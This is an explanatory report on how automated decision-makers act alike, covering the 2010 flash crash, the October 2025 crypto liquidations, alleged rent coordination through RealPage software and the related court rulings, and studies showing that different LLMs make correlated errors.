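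The researchers sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. To count as an intermediary, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash. On average, it also had to end each day with a position of no more than 5% of its trading volume and stay very close to that position during the day. The researchers called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. Because they based this selection on the three days before the crash, an account that behaved oddly on 6 May stayed in its group. Accounts whose net purchases or sales for a day were at least 15% of their trading volume were Fundamental Buyers or Sellers. Those that traded fewer than ten contracts were Small Traders. The rest, many of them probably arbitrageurs, were Opportunistic Traders.

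| Type of trader | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market Makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small Traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The intermediaries handled more than a third of the trading on 6 May but could hold very few contracts. The 16 High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, Fundamental Sellers sold almost 34,000 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. The Opportunistic Traders bought most of the difference. They could take more because many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

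Kirilenko and colleagues then asked whether the intermediaries had changed their behaviour. For each second, they compared the change in each group's holdings with the change in price in that second and the twenty before it. On the three ordinary days, the High Frequency Traders bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, by about 32 contracts for each tick, the smallest possible price change. Market Makers did the opposite, as expected of firms that buy what others want to sell. During the fall on 6 May, the Market Makers' pattern changed, but the researchers found no significant change in the High Frequency Traders' pattern.

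That finding is limited by what the data could detect. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, and the published margins of error are wide enough that the figure of 32 contracts could have shifted by about 40% either way without the test detecting it. The records also contain only completed trades, so the study could not have detected whether High Frequency Traders cancelled their waiting orders to buy. Still, the finding is evidence against the popular story that their programs panicked or went haywire.

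The ordinary behaviour of high-frequency traders could make a fall steeper. When only a few buying orders are left at the best price, a fast program can sell to the last of them and then offer to buy at the next price down. From 3 to 5 May, high-frequency traders made 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of those among the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped. On a quiet day, this makes a price change that was coming anyway happen perhaps a few milliseconds sooner. During the crash, buyers were disappearing, and the price fell through one level after another. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

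No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. A firm that trades all day has good reason to limit its position to a few thousand contracts, so that it isn't caught with a large one. On most days, someone else soon wants what it has bought. On 6 May, the 16 accounts reached their limits together and switched from buying to selling at the worst time. The fund's program also followed its instructions, though it lagged behind. Testing any of these programs on the previous three days' data would probably have revealed no fault, because the danger depended on how much the others were selling.

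### The buyers of individual shares withdraw

The five-second pause applied only to the E-mini. While its price recovered, some shares were still collapsing, because the firms that normally bought them had stopped.

Many of these firms had programs that paused automatically when prices or other measures moved too far. The fall in the index set off many of the pauses at about the same time, and staff then had to decide whether to start trading again. According to FOW, they told the regulators that they had wondered whether the prices on their screens were errors. They had also checked how close they were to their risk limits and whether their systems could handle so many orders. They also worried that the exchanges might later cancel some trades, which could leave a firm that had bought one share and sold another to balance the risk with only one of the two positions. Some feared that there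 had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

Some firms returned but offered much worse prices. Others stopped bidding, or went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only a few stocks. Meanwhile, more orders reached the exchanges. Dealers who usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent many of them there, and falling prices triggered the stop-loss orders that many small investors had left, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a given level.

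An order to sell at the best available price goes to the highest bidder, or to the next highest if that bidder leaves. Some market makers had a duty to quote prices at all times. When they did not want to trade, they met this duty with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real quotes were gone, the stub quotes were the best available, so the exchanges' computers matched orders with them.

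Most trading was far less extreme. About two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. But more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from that level. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but an investor who had sold at 50% below the 2:40 price had to accept the loss.

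A hypothetical example shows how separate safety rules can empty a market. Ten firms stand ready to buy a share. Under steady selling, the price falls 1% a minute with all ten buying. With fewer firms it falls proportionally faster, so with five it falls 2% a minute. The most cautious firm pauses its buying when the price is down 1%, the second when it is down 2%, and so on up to 10%. The first 1% drop takes a minute, the second takes 54 seconds and the tenth takes 6 seconds. After five and a half minutes, the price is down 10% and nobody is buying. If all the firms had stayed, the same fall would have taken ten minutes, and all ten would still be buying.

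Each of the ten firms watches the price rather than the other firms, but the price depends on how many of them are left. Their different limits only spread out the departures. With the same 5% limit, all ten would have stayed for five minutes and then left at once. Either way, when one firm leaves to protect itself, it removes a buyer that the other firms' precautions depend on.

### Was the big sale really the cause?

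Waddell & Reed denied that it had caused the crash, noting that many other firms had traded E-minis in the same minutes. Its 75,000 contracts were only about 1.5% of the roughly 5.1 million traded that day. The regulators blamed the speed at which it sold them. Only two sales in the previous twelve months had been at least as large, one of them also by Waddell & Reed. That earlier sale combined human traders with programs and took about five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The comparison supports the regulators, but it is imperfect because the market was also in a much worse state on 6 May.

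Themis Trading objects that a market should be able to absorb a seller who accounts for 9% of the volume, and blames the high-frequency traders' reselling instead. It adds that the program sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the price had begun to recover. FOW's times strengthen this argument. The program finished at 2:51, so it sold about 7,300 contracts a minute while the price was recovering, compared with about 2,600 a minute while it was falling. If the program's sales caused the crash, they did so only because so few others were willing to buy.

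Nanex, a company that sells market data, rejected the official account of how the program sold. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex argued the program had never accepted waiting buyers' prices, which would have made it a patient seller. The evidence is against this, because Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which take the best price available. Figures that Themis takes from the official report also show that about half of the sales before the pause went to waiting buyers.

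Delayed price data may also have contributed. The regulators did not think it was the main cause, but accepted that traders who doubt their data may stop trading. Because some firms had done this, late or faulty data could have made the second stage worse even if it played no part in the first.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara looked for signs of trouble before the big sale began. They used a measure of "order-flow toxicity", meaning the danger to market makers of trading with people who know more than they do. It divides trading into blocks of equal volume and calculates the imbalance between purchases and sales in each. If sellers start 700 of the trades in a block of 1,000 contracts and buyers start 300, the imbalance is 40%. A run of blocks dominated by sellers is a sign that market makers may be buying something that is about to fall. They found abnormal readings in the hours before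 the crash. That fits with the early drop in waiting orders, although a market that is already falling on bad news can also be one-sided.

Some studies blame fragmentation, since a share could trade on several exchanges at once. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the link between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. If arbitrageurs could no longer count on selling in SPY what they bought in E-minis, they would have had reason to stop buying, and the futures market would have lost the group that had absorbed most of the excess selling. Madhavan found that the funds that traded at stub quotes tended to be those whose trading was most spread across exchanges. This helps explain which prices became absurd, but the E-mini traded on a single exchange and crashed first.

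In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead others. He used a program to post large sell orders, which made it look as if many sellers were waiting. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The authorities said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May, but he had switched off the program a few minutes before the low point. He had also used it on many other days without a similar crash. He may have weakened an already weak market, but he is unlikely to have been the sole cause of the crash.

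It is hard to settle how much each of these contributed. The official report and the study by Kirilenko and colleagues agree on much, but they aren't independent. The regulators based part of their account on the researchers' preliminary analysis, and some of the researchers had worked for the CFTC. The account-level data are confidential, so few others can check them. In the 2014 version of the paper, the researchers write that the CFTC cut off academic access to the relevant data after they published their first results, and that this prevented them from estimating what the fast traders' behaviour cost market makers.

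### Copying, or one price that everybody watched?

The explanations differ over what weakened the market and who pushed it down, but most don't require traders to copy one another. The fund sold to protect its shares. High-frequency traders sold because they had reached their limits, and arbitrageurs sold shares because they had bought futures. Market makers in individual shares withdrew because prices had moved too far. These programs had different owners, purposes and behavior. Kirilenko and colleagues describe them as unrelated algorithms whose actions can cascade through the whole financial system.

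The programs affected each other through the price and, in the fund's case, through trading volume, both of which reflect what everybody else is doing. The fund's program sold more when others traded more, but this was not herding in the strict sense, because the program had no view of the E-mini's worth to set aside. It would have reacted in the same way to a rise in volume caused by eager buyers. The crash was mainly a common-signal response, but unlike a road closure notice, the signal changed as the agents reacted to it, with the price on 6 May falling further each time somebody acted on it.

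There was probably some genuine herding among the people deciding whether to switch their programs back on. Those who feared an unknown catastrophe had no bad news of their own, but they inferred from other people's trades that somebody else must have some, like the second diner in Banerjee's example. The inference was rational but, on this occasion, wrong. Nobody has measured how many firms stayed out of the market for this reason rather than because of suspect data or risk limits. Spoofing also depends on such inferences, because a false order only works if other traders believe it reveals something.

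The funds of 2007 got into trouble because they held similar portfolios. In the futures market of 2010, the most damaging combination was two quite different programs, one selling according to trading volume and the other reselling whatever it bought. The volume loop could not have worked in this way if either program had traded only with copies of itself. Variety among agents reduces the errors they share, but it does not rule out harm when each agent's output becomes another's input.

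### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply after the United States threatened 100% tariffs on China. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that more than $19 billion of positions were liquidated in about a day. Many crypto traders borrow from the exchange on which they trade, and the exchange automatically closes their positions when their own money no longer covers the risk.

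The common signal was news from outside the market, and the programs that sold next did so to enforce limits on debt. In both respects the episode is closer to August 2007 than to the flash crash, though it unfolded much faster. FTI Consulting adds that crypto trades around the clock and lacks automatic trading halts.

The amount of damage is less clear than the headline figure suggests. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, from a law firm's series on digital assets, describes $19.3 billion as value destroyed and counts at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts. But a trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 holds a $100 position, and can lose only $10 of their own money when the exchange closes it. The cause is also still in dispute. SKrypto's list of possible causes includes a deliberate attack, a systemic failure, too much leverage and a lack of regulation of market makers. FTI Consulting and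 SKrypto are both outside advisers, and establishing how much of the selling was forced, and whether market makers withdrew as they had in 2010, would require the exchanges' own records.

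## Did landlords who used the same pricing software raise rents together?

Landlords who price alike can profit at their tenants' expense, whereas the quantitative funds that acted alike in August 2007 lost money themselves. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords who compete for the same tenants. Tenants began suing the company and its customers in 2022. The Justice Department sued in August 2024, but the case was settled without a trial, so the government never had to prove its claims. The most detailed study of rents suggests that the landlords did price jointly, and that this added about $25 a month to the average rent set with such software in 2019. The researchers had no access to the software's code, so they inferred this from a model of how renters choose apartments.

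### How the software arrived at a rent

The Justice Department lists three products that RealPage licensed: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO). AIRM succeeded YieldStar. LRO belonged to a competitor until RealPage bought it in December 2017.

The exact calculation is secret, but *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) collects what RealPage has published about it. According to the company, the software first uses the building's own rents and vacancies to determine whether a rent should rise, fall or stay the same. It then uses anonymised rent data from many sources to estimate how strongly renters react to price, which is called the elasticity of demand. This estimate determines how far the rent should move. If a building loses 3% of its tenants when it raises rent by 1%, the elasticity is −3. The most profitable rent is higher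 when renters react less.

The lawsuit was largely about whose data the software used. According to the summary of the complaint in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), RealPage used landlords' commercially sensitive data both to train its pricing models and to recommend individual rents. According to the complaint itself, published on GovInfo, AIRM's model learned its general settings from competitors' data, then used more of their data to recommend a rent for each floor plan, and finally for each apartment. The private data included competing buildings' future occupancy. LRO instead relied mainly on what landlords themselves entered about their competitors.

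A property manager then saw the recommended rents on a screen and could accept or review them. The government alleged that RealPage made recommendations easy to accept and slow to decline. It also alleged that RealPage pushed customers to switch on automatic acceptance and supplied pricing advisers as a check on managers. Managers reportedly accepted 80% to 90% of recommendations.

The Justice Department also alleged that some features limited rent cuts. Reed Smith's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Pressure*, a law firm's summary of the settlement, calls these limits "governors" and reports that they must now apply equally to rent increases and decreases. Suppose, with invented figures, that weak demand calls for a 3% cut but the governor allows only 1% a week. If only one landlord used the software, that landlord would lose tenants to competitors who cut rents faster. If most competitors use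 it too, the same limit slows their cuts, so each landlord loses less from the delay.

Some of this is undisputed. RealPage has said that it used pooled rent data and that landlords could change or ignore its recommendations. It has also said how many apartments it priced. The government's claims about how RealPage used the data, what its software's features were for and what landlords told each other at its meetings remain allegations. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that RealPage's consent to the judgment is neither evidence against the company nor an admission.

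Calder-Wang and Kim calculate from RealPage's figures that the software priced about 4.2 million apartments in 2023. This was a tenth of all rentals in American metropolitan areas, but more than 30% of those in buildings with at least 20 apartments. By 2019, the twenty largest management companies all used this kind of pricing software.

Calder-Wang and Kim also measured market concentration with an index that sums the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the Justice Department treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. When Calder-Wang and Kim grouped the apartment buildings in their ten-city sample by owner, the score was below 80, the level for 125 equal-sized owners. When they grouped buildings by pricing software instead, Seattle scored nearly 3,000, equivalent to three or four equal-sized firms. A city with many landlords can therefore have few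 independent sources of pricing decisions.

### Three routes to the same rent

Similar rents could have come from pooled private data, from one vendor's pricing rule, or from an understanding among the landlords.

Pooled data can change rents even if landlords compete as hard as before. A landlord who learns that nearby buildings will have many vacancies next month has reason to cut rents now, and one who learns that they are full has reason to charge more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that recent antitrust actions treat pooling data as equivalent to fixing prices, although in economic theory shared information can change prices without collusion. Their paper, a preliminary draft, sets out a method for distinguishing the effects of shared information from those of collusion.

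A pricing rule can weaken competition even without private data, if landlords simply accept the rents it recommends. The vendor's software may recommend the rents that are best for its customers as a group, either because someone designed it to or because it measures demand badly.

If landlords have an understanding, each accepts high rent recommendations because it expects its competitors to do the same. They don't need to have met. It may be enough for each landlord to know which others use the software and to trust them not to undercut the recommended rents.

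In principle, one could separate these three effects by changing one thing at a time. Removing the private data would end the first effect but leave in place a rule that favours joint profit. Giving each landlord a different vendor would remove the shared rule, but landlords who had an understanding could still coordinate by other means. None of the three is herding in the strict sense. A manager who accepts a recommendation may set aside her own judgement, but she defers to the software supplier and need not know what any other landlord has done.

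### Would a vendor want to recommend high rents?

According to Calder-Wang and Kim, Joseph Harrington, an economist who modelled outsourced pricing in 2022, argues that a software vendor should want to recommend competitive prices, because higher prices could put customers off the software. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices, which rise as more landlords sign up, could also help a vendor show its value and keep its customers.

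An invented example illustrates the main point of disagreement. Two landlords own similar buildings and, for simplicity, have no costs. Each lets 120 apartments, minus 8 for every $100 of its own rent, plus 4 for every $100 of the other landlord's rent.

| Situation | Rent | Apartments let | Monthly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each landlord sets its own best rent | $1,000 | 80 | $80,000 |
| A vendor sets both rents for the highest total | $1,500 | 60 | $90,000 |
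| One landlord leaves the vendor, the other stays at $1,500 | $1,125 | 90 | $101,250 |

The last row gives the income of the landlord who stops using the software. The one who keeps using it and charges $1,500 rents out only 45 apartments and collects $67,500. If the vendor's rents are fixed at $1,500, either landlord would earn more without the software, so neither would pay for it. This is the problem Harrington raises.

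The result changes if the vendor recalculates when a customer leaves. With one customer left, the vendor has no other landlord's profits to consider, so it recommends the competitive rent and both landlords charge $1,000. Leaving would then cost a landlord $10,000 a month, so the vendor can charge a landlord up to that much to stay. A vendor that updates its recommendations often could therefore profit from weaker competition, even if the landlords never agreed on anything.

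The vendor need not intend high rents either. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways software could arrive at them by mistake, such as learning from price changes that competitors make at the same time. In the example, a landlord who cuts the rent by $100 alone gains 8 apartments, but if both landlords always cut together, each gains only 4. A program that learned from such data would underestimate how much renters react to price, and the rent that maximises income based on that estimate is exactly $1,500. Its forecast of 60 apartments would come true in both buildings, so its own results would not reveal the error.

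This would be a shared error, and adding customers would not average it out, because each new landlord whose rents move with the others' adds data with the same fault.

### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim studied rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 their data covered more than 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas. They found out which management companies used which software, and from what year, by searching old conference surveys, press releases and social media.

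The researchers first compared users of the software with non-users in the same city and the same range of building quality. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments. In the recovery, especially from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more vacancies. To allow for the possibility that local conditions led buildings to adopt the software, the researchers also predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where its manager worked, and the pattern held.

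The rent cuts during the recession are good evidence that the software helped landlords follow demand. A program that only coordinated rents would have kept them above those of non-users in bad years too. The increases during the recovery are ambiguous, because following demand and coordinating would both raise rents in a boom.

The researchers then compared neighbourhoods within the same city. Where more buildings used the same software, its users charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. High demand doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a booming neighbourhood where more landlords used the software should have fuller apartments as well as higher rents. Higher costs could still explain it, because they might lead landlords to charge more and accept more vacancies.

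To deal with costs, they built a model of how renters in ten cities choose among apartments. They estimated that a typical building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data raise their rents by 1%, together they lose only 1.3%. From these figures, the researchers calculated the profit margin that landlords would choose if they cared only about their own buildings, and the larger margin they would choose if they cared equally about every building on the same software. Subtracting a margin from the actual rent gives an implied cost. A building's true costs should not depend on how closely its competitors resemble it, so a margin is more believable if its implied costs depend less on that resemblance.

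The test favoured joint profit maximisation over competition for YieldStar's users and, separately, for LRO's users in the years before RealPage bought LRO, with test statistics of 2.93 and 2.67 against the usual threshold of 1.96. The researchers found no significant sign that users of one program coordinated with users of the other. After the purchase, the test could not clearly distinguish full coordination among all RealPage customers from competition, though it still favoured weaker degrees of coordination. RealPage has said that it kept the two databases separate, which would fit this result.

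LRO did not need the same kind or amount of private data from competitors, yet its users also appear to have priced jointly. If so, pooled private data cannot be the whole explanation, and a shared pricing rule may be enough. But the test may have picked up something else that LRO's users shared, such as similar managers or an understanding among themselves. Government lawyers have also disagreed about LRO. The Justice Department described it as a less restrictive alternative, but Holland & Knight (2025) report that the attorney general of Washington, DC, devoted a long part of his complaint to how it was programmed.

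### How much did tenants pay?

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added $13.60 a month to the average user's rents in 2009 and $24.90 in 2019, as the software spread. The 2019 figure is less than 2% of $1,431, the average rent their conference slides give for the ten cities. Over 4.2 million apartments, it comes to $105 million a month. The researchers put the yearly total at about $1.5 billion, but twelve times their monthly figure is $1.26 billion.

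In December 2024, President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing charity NLIHC, reports the estimate as $70 a month for each apartment in buildings that used the software, or more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The estimate covers only the cost of coordination, not the software's whole effect on rents.

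| Estimate | Added rent per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, for 2019 | $25 | Landlords coordinate only with users of the same program |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, for 2019 | $53 | All RealPage customers coordinate, including LRO's |
| Council of Economic Advisers, for 2023 | $70 | Earlier demand estimates by Calder-Wang and Kim |

The White House figure relies on the study's own estimates, so it is not independent support for the study. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), the Council's economists took their elasticities (−4.79 for a single building and −1.93 for all buildings together) from a 2024 version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. They assumed that the elasticity landlords face moves in a straight line from the first number to the second as the software spreads. Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised both numbers. The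 Council's calculation shows what coordination would cost under these assumptions, but it is not a new test of whether landlords coordinated.

The $25 estimate could be too low or too high. Calder-Wang and Kim think it is probably too low, because competitors without the software can also charge more when its users do. However, their result depends on the demand model and on what they assume about costs. Their data on who managed each building date from 2019, so they may count some buildings as users before they adopted the software, which they expect to make coordination harder to detect.

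### Does the software merely follow demand?

The industry's main reply is that the software helps landlords find the right price. In *The Myth Of Computerized Price Fixing In Rental Housing*, AAMD, a landlords' association, argues that overpricing is costly because landlords can never recover the rent for days when an apartment stands empty. The software recommends raising rents when apartments fill quickly and cutting them when apartments stand empty. The rent cuts in the recession support this account and are hard to reconcile with the claim that the software only ever raised rents.

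But software that follows demand can also coordinate rents. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate both effects for Seattle. In 2009, when few buildings there used the software, its quicker response to weak demand lowered rents by more than coordination raised them. In 2019, with many more users and strong demand, both effects raised rents. Non-users were slow both to cut rents when demand was weak and to raise them when it was strong. Across the ten cities, the researchers estimate that non-users' margins were about 49% above the most profitable level in 2009 to 2011 and 29% below it in 2016 to 2019. Part of the gap between users and non-users in the later years therefore comes from non-users charging less than the most profitable rent. This benefited their tenants, so software that corrects such mistakes can cost tenants money without any coordination.

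In an argument published by PYMNTS, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explain why coordination might be worth little to landlords. Normally, a firm that raises its price loses customers to competitors, and coordination is profitable because the group keeps those customers. But apartment buildings are usually almost full, so the building next door can take in few of the tenants who leave, and the two landlords would gain little by coordinating. This is consistent with an effect as small as $25. They also note that a landlord may leave an apartment empty for a while in the hope of a better rent later, so vacancies alone are weak evidence of a cartel.

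One way to tell whether pricing programs weaken competition or only follow demand better is to compare sellers that have competitors with sellers that don't. If a program only follows demand better, it should affect a lone seller too. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu made this comparison for German petrol stations in a 2024 paper. They had no list of stations that used pricing programs, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's summary, prices rose after adoption in markets with two stations but not in markets with one. This supports the view that pricing programs can weaken competition, but it is less informative about RealPage because the comparison does not single out competitors who share a vendor.

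### Where the courts have drawn the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against price fixing, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Firms that charge similar or high prices do not break it unless they have agreed on something. When competing firms share a supplier, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with the firms are the spokes, and an agreement among the firms themselves is the rim. The most serious kind of price-fixing claim requires an agreement among the firms, not just contracts with the same supplier.

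Two federal appeals courts have applied this to pricing software, both in cases about Cendyn's hotel software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued hotels in Las Vegas, claiming that the hotels conspired with each other and that each hotel's licence with Cendyn restrained trade. A lower court rejected both claims, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). The guests had dropped the conspiracy claim by the time the Ninth Circuit ruled, on 15 August 2025, so the judges considered only the licences. They ruled for the hotels. As Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) explains, the licences did not require a hotel to charge any particular rate or to coordinate with anyone, and the guests had not alleged that hotels exchanged confidential prices through the software. Law360 reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the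 case on 20 April 2026.

The second case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, concerns casino hotels in Atlantic City. The trial judge dismissed it and, according to Holland & Knight (2026), found that the guests who sued had never clearly alleged that the software pooled the hotels' private data. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let a claim of price fixing by algorithm survive a motion to dismiss.

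The opinion, in FindLaw's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*, relies on several allegations taken together. The guests allege that each hotel sent the software its current, private prices and occupancy, knowing that its competitors did too. They also allege that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommended rates, that staff needed special permission to override them, and that a former Cendyn executive urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". The judges gave particular weight to the hotels being casinos. A casino with an empty room loses the guest's gambling as well as the room rate, so it would normally cut its rates when occupancy falls. According to the complaint, the hotels together rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The judges reasoned that this made sense only if each hotel could count on the others not to undercut it.

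The hotels objected that they had adopted the software over fourteen years and had always kept the final say on their rates. The judges answered that the guests were complaining about what the hotels did from 2018 onwards, when all of them used the software. They added that an agreement on prices is still an agreement if some firms occasionally depart from it. An outside group asked whether petrol stations that used the same spreadsheet formula would also be conspirators. The judges distinguished separate use of the same tool from a hub that gathers competitors' private data and turns it into price recommendations for them.

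The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether the Las Vegas hotels had conspired. The Third Circuit had to assume that the allegations were true, and it said that it drew no conclusion about how Cendyn's software works. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) noted after *Gibson* that lower courts have reached varying results.

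The case against RealPage was closer to the Atlantic City case, because the government alleged that AIRM and YieldStar used competitors' current private data. Under current rulings, buying the same software as a competitor is not enough for liability. A court may infer an agreement from pooled private data and near-automatic acceptance of recommended prices, especially if each firm knows that the others take part. A vendor's rule that raises everyone's prices without private data or any understanding is much harder to challenge under Section 1. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about LRO, such a rule may have caused some of the added rent.

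### Why nothing crashed

The flash crash took minutes, and the quantitative funds' losses took a few days. Joint pricing, if Calder-Wang and Kim are right, raised rents gradually over a decade. The increases stayed limited because landlords respond only partly to each other. In the two-building example, a landlord's most profitable rent is $750 plus a quarter of the other's rent. If one charges $100 more, the other has reason to add $25, the first then has reason to add about $6, and the increases soon fade out. For the funds in 2007, a price fall could lead to sales that caused a further fall almost as large, or even larger if the funds had borrowed enough.

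The users also had little reason to stop. A fund in a crowded trade wanted to leave before the others did, whereas a landlord benefits when competitors use the same software, as long as they keep their rents up. Calder-Wang and Kim report that 96.5% of RealPage's customers renewed in 2019. Tenants paid for any coordination, and they had no say in which software their landlord used. They could not have detected an extra $25 in their rent, because they had no way of knowing what the rent would otherwise have been.

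## How alike are the decisions of LLM agents, and what makes them alike?

RealPage's customers all used one company's software to calculate rents, whereas owners of LLM agents can choose among models from many companies. Tests of single decisions suggest that this choice adds less variety than one might expect. Models from competing companies often make the same mistakes, and copies of one model do so even more often. In most of these tests the models could not see each other's answers, so the similarity must come from the models themselves or from what they were given to read, and is not herding in the strict sense.

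### The same wrong answers

Two good models often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard where 71 models had answered multiple-choice exam questions, a pair chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random picks.

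Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. It is more telling that accurate models shared more of their errors than weak models did, even after the researchers controlled for the models' developers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty employers who each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so not all of the difference is error.

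Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Goel and colleagues subtracted this chance agreement and divided the remainder by its maximum possible value. They also counted two different wrong answers as disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

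Two papers also suggest that different LLMs make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98%. The 87% is better evidence of shared errors than the vote, because a vote that includes weak models can lose to the best one even if their errors are unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human figures come from earlier research, and all forecasters share part of their error whenever an event surprises everybody.

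### Are the models alike, or are some questions just hard?

Unrelated models can fail the same question simply because it is hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that earlier researchers mistook some of this agreement for similarity between models. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they accounted for both, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the paper by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly correcting his own result.

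Jo and colleagues show that the correction has its own weakness. It counts a question as hard if many of the models get it wrong. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed alike, because every mistake they shared made the question look hard. The likeness reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. If all available models share a blind spot, this method can't distinguish it from a hard question.

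One solution is to measure difficulty with models other than the ones being tested. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested LLMs as judges that pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, the three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Controlling for each pair's difficulty, as measured with small open models, barely changed the average correlation among frontier models, which went from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second set of questions, the average fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

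This is the best evidence that current leading models share errors for reasons other than difficulty, but it rests on few mistakes. Each of the three judges was wrong on only about 30 of the 400 pairs, and the margin of error for the 0.56 figure runs from 0.42 to 0.68. Any errors in the answer key would also make good judges appear to be wrong on the same pairs.

This dispute matters little to an owner who only averages ten agents' answers, because a shared error survives the averaging whether it came from similar training or from a misleading question. The cause matters when someone tries to reduce the error, because a new model may help if the cause is similar training but probably won't if it is a misleading question.

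### The panel test of trading decisions

In addition to their market simulations, Ross and colleagues ran a panel test that was closer to trading than exam questions are. Seven models each responded five times to the same 64 descriptions of a market, and the researchers averaged the five trades for each description. The descriptions varied the gap between the share's price and its true value, the share's recent trend, its volatility and the views of analysts.

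Any sensible trader buys a share that is too cheap, so the researchers removed this response before comparing the models. For each model, they fitted a straight line relating its trades to the price gap and kept only the remainder, which is the actual trade minus the trade the line predicts. For example, if a model usually buys one share for every dollar of underpricing but buys 26 when a share is $20 too cheap, the remainder is 6. Two models count as alike if their remainders tend to be high in the same scenarios and low in the same others. The average correlation between two models' remainders was about 0.5.

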